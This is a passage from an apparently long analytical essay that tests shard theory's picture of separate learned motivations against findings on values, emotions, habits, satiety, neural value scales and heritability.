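These correlations can also be read as measurements along a continuum. In the Italian sample, the correlations with age for five neighboring values, in their order on the combined map, were −0.26 for being dependable, 0.03 for caring about people close to one, −0.13 for tolerance, 0.17 for justice and 0.26 for nature. This looks more like an uneven slope than a few separate levels, though five values from 388 people are too few to tell.

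Later studies suggest that the circle is fairly robust. Schwartz and Cieciuch's *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* found that a revised questionnaire reliably measured 15 of the 19 values in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* recovered the expected order from a different questionnaire, with only one item, pleasure, outside its expected area. But the researchers had selected suitable items and used the theory to guide the scaling, so this was a fairly weak test. None of these studies gives a reason to think there are 19 values rather than 10 or 25.

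### Kinds of people and parts of a person

Psychologists have also tested directly for categories, using the taxometric methods described earlier. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 findings from 183 articles. Findings that supported a dimension outnumbered those that supported a category by five to one, and the average index was 0.40, on the dimensional side. Normal personality was among the areas with the strongest evidence for dimensions, and no area clearly favored categories.

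Few of these findings are directly about motivations. Of the 17 areas that Haslam and colleagues compared, 11 were kinds of mental disorder, such as depression or eating disorders. Only five concerned normal psychological variation, including personality and sexuality. The review is good evidence that people usually differ by degree, but it contains little about ordinary desires for food, company or status.

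Six conditions remained plausible candidates for real categories: alcohol use disorder, problem gambling, intermittent explosive disorder, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia. Alcohol use disorder and problem gambling are relevant to learned motivation because both involve behavior that reward strengthens. But heavy drinkers could form a real category without having a separate component in the brain. If each drink makes the next one more likely, small initial differences could grow until most people drink either a little or a lot, even though the same continuous process produced both groups.

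Sampling can also create false categories. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 taxometric studies of autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), dyslexia and language impairment. Many of the studies that found categories had recruited patients and other participants separately and then merged them, which leaves out many of the people in between. In the review's simulations, this consistently made a continuous trait look like a category. The review concluded that ADHD and language impairment appear to be continuous, while the evidence for autism as a category is stronger but remains uncertain because of the sampling. Testing a drink-fetching network with only juice and milk has the same problem, because it leaves out anything in between.

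These studies compare people with one another, so even perfect sampling wouldn't settle whether shards are separate within a person. Arm length varies continuously, and people with long left arms nearly always have long right arms, so a taxometric study would find one dimension and no types of people, even though everyone has two arms. Likewise, people could differ continuously in how much they want juice and company, while each person has a separate circuit for each want. Schwartz's circle has the same limitation. Two values can be neighbors on it because the same people tend to hold both, whether or not the values share a mechanism within each person.

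### Emotions joined by gradients

Emotions reflect what a person feels at a given moment more closely than broad values do. In *Self-report Captures 27 Distinct Categories of Emotion Bridged by Continuous Gradients*, Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner (2017) studied emotions by showing people 2,185 short videos of things like births, spiders and accidents. Some viewers described their feelings in their own words, some rated the videos for 34 named emotions, and others rated general qualities such as how pleasant or arousing the experience was.

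Cowen and Keltner then looked for response patterns that recurred across separate groups of viewers. They reported 27 kinds of emotional experience, which the emotion names captured better than the general qualities did. But the borders between the emotions were fuzzy. Some videos fell along a path from anxiety through fear and horror to disgust, and others along a path from calmness through the appreciation of beauty to awe. This resembles Pope's picture of recognizable regions with many cases in between.

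The evidence for the number 27 is weaker than the evidence for the gradients. The statistical method counts the independent ways the ratings vary, not the number of clusters. A phone screen, for example, needs three numbers to specify a color, for red, green and blue, but it can display far more than three colors, with no gaps between them. The map Cowen and Keltner used to display the videos can also exaggerate clusters, because the technique behind it preserves small distances much better than large ones.

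Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued in *Nature of Emotion Categories* (2018) that the categories partly reflected the methods. People who choose from a list of emotion words tend to give answers that match the list. Cowen and Keltner defended their results in a reply, and some of their viewers had used their own words, which partly answers this objection. But Cowen and Keltner had also searched for videos that would evoke particular emotions, which probably favored clear examples over mixed ones. The gradients appeared anyway, so they may be the more robust finding. Both sides relied on what people say they feel, however, and people may describe a continuous experience as separate emotions because language gives them separate words.

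### Two ways of pressing a lever

Researchers can examine the underlying mechanisms directly in animals. One important experiment, outcome devaluation, tests whether an animal is acting for the sake of a result. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, the rat is given the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

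A rat that presses less must be using what it knows about the food, because it has had no chance to learn that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Psychologists call this behavior goal-directed. If the rat keeps pressing as much as before, the behavior is a habit. Rats usually start out goal-directed and form habits after long training.

Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau (2003), in *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats*, found that damage to the prelimbic cortex and damage to the infralimbic cortex, two neighboring areas near the front of the brain, had opposite effects on this change. The researchers damaged one area or the other before training.

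| Rats | After limited training | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| No brain damage | Goal-directed | Habitual |
| Prelimbic damage | Habitual | Habitual |
| Infralimbic damage | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |

Each form of control can fail while the other survives, a kind of result that the maze-solving network didn't yield. If one continuous system produced both, and habits needed more of it, damage should have weakened them in a fixed order. Such a system might explain why a rat would lose its habits first and its goal-directed behavior later, but not easily why damage in a different place has the reverse effect.

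Later experiments clarified what the two areas do. Coutureau and Killcross temporarily switched off infralimbic cortex in rats that had already formed a habit, and the rats became sensitive to the food's value again. So the habit had suppressed the goal-directed system without erasing it. Ostlund and Balleine (2005) found that prelimbic damage after training did not prevent goal-directed behavior. Prelimbic cortex therefore seems necessary for learning what an action leads to, but not for storing or using that knowledge.

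These parts don't correspond to different motivations, however. Both systems made the rats press a lever for the same food, after the same rewards. Counting by target or by history therefore gives one shard, while counting by mechanism gives at least two. In the juice example, the division separates "if juice is in front of me, grab it" from the ability to plan a way to some juice, rather than separating juice from friendship. A rat with one habit for getting food and another for getting water might well use infralimbic cortex for both.

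The evidence is also weaker for people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in human volunteers through longer training. People do have habits, so the training was probably too short or the tasks too artificial. But we would need better evidence to conclude that the neat division in the rats' behavior carries over to human motivation.

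### Full of one food

Eating is a better test of whether desires for different things are separate. In *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man* (1981), Barbara Rolls and colleagues asked people to rate several foods and then eat as much as they wanted of one. Afterward, people rated that food much less pleasant, while their ratings of the others changed little. People also ate more at a second course if it was a different food.

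Specific satiety rules out a single appetite for food that goes up or down as a whole. It works somewhat like silencing the juice circuit in a network and finding that milk is unaffected. Recordings from monkeys suggest that a food becomes less appealing after they eat a lot of it, rather than harder to taste. Edmund Rolls and colleagues found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes, that responded less and less to a food as the monkey filled up on it but still responded to other foods. Neurons at an earlier stage of taste processing kept responding to the food much as before.

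The appetites are not completely separate either. Barbara Rolls and her colleagues also found that satiety can spread to similar foods, for example from one savory dish to another. But such experiments use only a few courses, and the foods usually differ in several ways at once, so the results can't show whether the effect fades steadily or drops sharply between savory and sweet foods. Testing this would require something like the series of drinks from apple juice to plain milk, with volunteers filling up on one drink and rating all five.

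### Comparing apples with money

People also choose between things that satisfy different appetites. Economists have long modeled such choices as if people put every option on a single scale. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher (2012), in *The Root of All Value*, looked for this scale in the brain by combining data from 13 imaging studies. They found that activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, rose with how much people valued an option, whatever the kind of reward.

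This may seem to count against separate motivations, but a shared scale needs something to compare. Suppose the value of each drink is its usual appeal $a$, reduced by satiety $s$ for that particular drink:

$$V = a(1-s).$$

Suppose apple juice has an appeal of 6 and milk an appeal of 4. A child who has had neither prefers the juice. Two glasses of juice might reduce the appeal of juice by half, to 3, and that of milk by a tenth, to 3.6, so the child now chooses milk. Satiety works almost separately for each drink, but the choice depends on a single comparison. Damage to the input for juice would not affect the child's interest in milk, whereas damage to the comparison could disrupt every choice.

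Single neurons seem to show both stages. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from monkeys as they chose between different amounts of two juices. Some neurons tracked the value of one particular juice on offer, while others tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. An imaging study by Levy and Glimcher found a similar arrangement in people. One region tracked the value of food but not money, another tracked money but not food, and a third tracked both.

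Damage to the shared region also has roughly the expected effect. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2007) asked people to choose between many pairs of items, such as foods or colors. Those with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe were more likely to contradict themselves, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They could still choose and had preferences, so this region can't be where all wanting happens, but it seems to help people rank what they want consistently.

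The smallest region imaging studies can measure contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, so separate groups of cells for food and money could be mixed together there and look like one common signal. Overlap on a scan is therefore weak evidence that the same cells handle both, and a region that values both on a common scale could still contain finer divisions.

A common scale favors some rules for combining bids over others. If the brain represents juice and company as amounts of one quantity, it can add or compare them directly and has less need for a vote or negotiation. Ainslie's drinker also compares drinks and clear mornings in the same units. But we can't infer the number of inputs from the scale. An undivided system that scored every drink by its sweetness, thickness and temperature could produce the same values as separate systems for juice and milk. Specific satiety is better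 evidence about the inputs because it changes one at a time, and its spread to similar foods suggests that some inputs overlap.

### What genes contribute

Shard theory also makes a claim about where human motivations come from, which the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticized in October 2022. He called shard theory a relatively "Blank Slate" account because it assumes that most of the brain starts with near-random wiring and that the genome supplies little more than crude reward circuits. He argued that if this were true, it would be hard to explain why values are heritable.

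Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing twins. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary, so a trait that depends on genes should be more similar in identical twins. If the correlation is 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins, the standard estimate of heritability is twice the difference, or 40 percent. The family environment that twins share would account for another 10 percent, and experiences they don't share and measurement error would account for the remaining 50 percent.

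Miller cited a large body of such studies. Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined twin studies of 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49 percent. Political values are about 40 percent heritable, and researchers have also found genetic influences on food preferences, religiosity and moral attitudes. Growing up in the same family often explains surprisingly little of the variation.

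Pope and Turner answered Miller in online comments. They thought he had misunderstood their assumption about random wiring, which concerned the fine local connections in the cortex. The assumption still allowed for genetic differences in reward circuits, including circuits that become active only at a certain age or differ between the sexes. Miller had also pointed to genetic influences on the insulation of nerve fibers throughout the cortex. The reply was that genes can affect which areas get more insulation without specifying how to recognize a dog or how boldly to flirt.

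Turner's most useful example was mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution is unlikely to have built a circuit for algebra. Genes could instead affect how quickly certain areas learn, or how their neurons are initially connected. He expected similar explanations for heritable biases. Pope later conceded on AXRP that the genome specifies some regions more than others, which gives genes a larger role but still leaves most of the explanation to learning.

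A simple calculation supports their general point. Suppose each pouch of juice strengthens a child's juice-shard by 0.1 on average, but genes that affect the response to sugar make this figure vary between children, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Each pouch also adds a random change of about 0.3, as in the earlier example of noisy credit. After $n$ pouches, genetic differences contribute a variance of $(0.03n)^2$ and accidents contribute $0.09n$, so the heritability of the shard's strength is

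$$\frac{0.0009n^2}{0.0009n^2 + 0.09n} = \frac{n}{n+100}.$$

It is 20 percent after 25 pouches and 80 percent after 400. The motivation in this example is entirely learned, and no gene encodes anything about juice pouches.

The same calculation answers another of Miller's arguments. He thought shard theory implied that heritability should fall with age, as experience came to matter more than the genes that set up the reward circuits. But heritability often rises, and for intelligence it goes from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood. The numbers in the example were chosen to match that rise, but heritability will increase whenever the effects of steady genetic differences between learners accumulate faster than the effects of chance events.

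Miller's criticism of Turner is harder to assess. Turner argued that the genome can't directly make people afraid of death, because people learn the concept of death and where it forms in the brain isn't predictable. Miller replied that the genome also builds a spine without "scanning" one. That is true, but a spine develops in nearly the same place in everyone. The comparison works only if concepts do too, or if genes can act on them in some other way. The behavior of the salt-deprived rats suggests that genes sometimes can.

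Growing up in the same family seems to have only a weak effect on people's values, which is probably the most awkward finding for shard theory. Two adopted children in one household often eat the same meals, attend the same church and receive praise for the same things. If similar rewards produce similar shards, we might expect their values to be more alike than studies usually find. One answer is that the children don't receive the same rewards. At a birthday party, a child who responds strongly to company might find the games rewarding, while her brother cares mainly about the cake. Each will then seek out more of what was rewarding, so their histories will diverge further. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any difference between siblings could come from some unnoticed difference in their rewards.

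It also complicates counting shards by their history. Pope and Turner group computations by similar reinforcement events, but the party was a different reinforcement event for each child. A complete film of both childhoods wouldn't be enough to count either child's shards, because whether two events are similar depends partly on how the child's innate circuits respond to them. If sugar and praise activate largely the same circuit in one child and different circuits in another, the same events might form one shard in the first child and two in the second.

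Partly innate motivations are a further difficulty. The rats' attraction to the salt sprayer has no reinforcement history, so it doesn't belong to a shard under the definition. If we left such motivations out, a full count of a person's shards would omit some of what moves them. Grouping by target would include them, but it would mean giving up the theory's main claim about how values form.

We can't infer from heritability alone how many motivations there are. Each gene tends to affect many traits, and each trait depends on many genes. For example, a gene that strengthened the response to every kind of reward would make its carriers keener on juice, company and novelty. The three desires would then be correlated across a population, and a questionnaire might well record them as one trait, even if each person had learned them from different rewards and stored them in different circuits.
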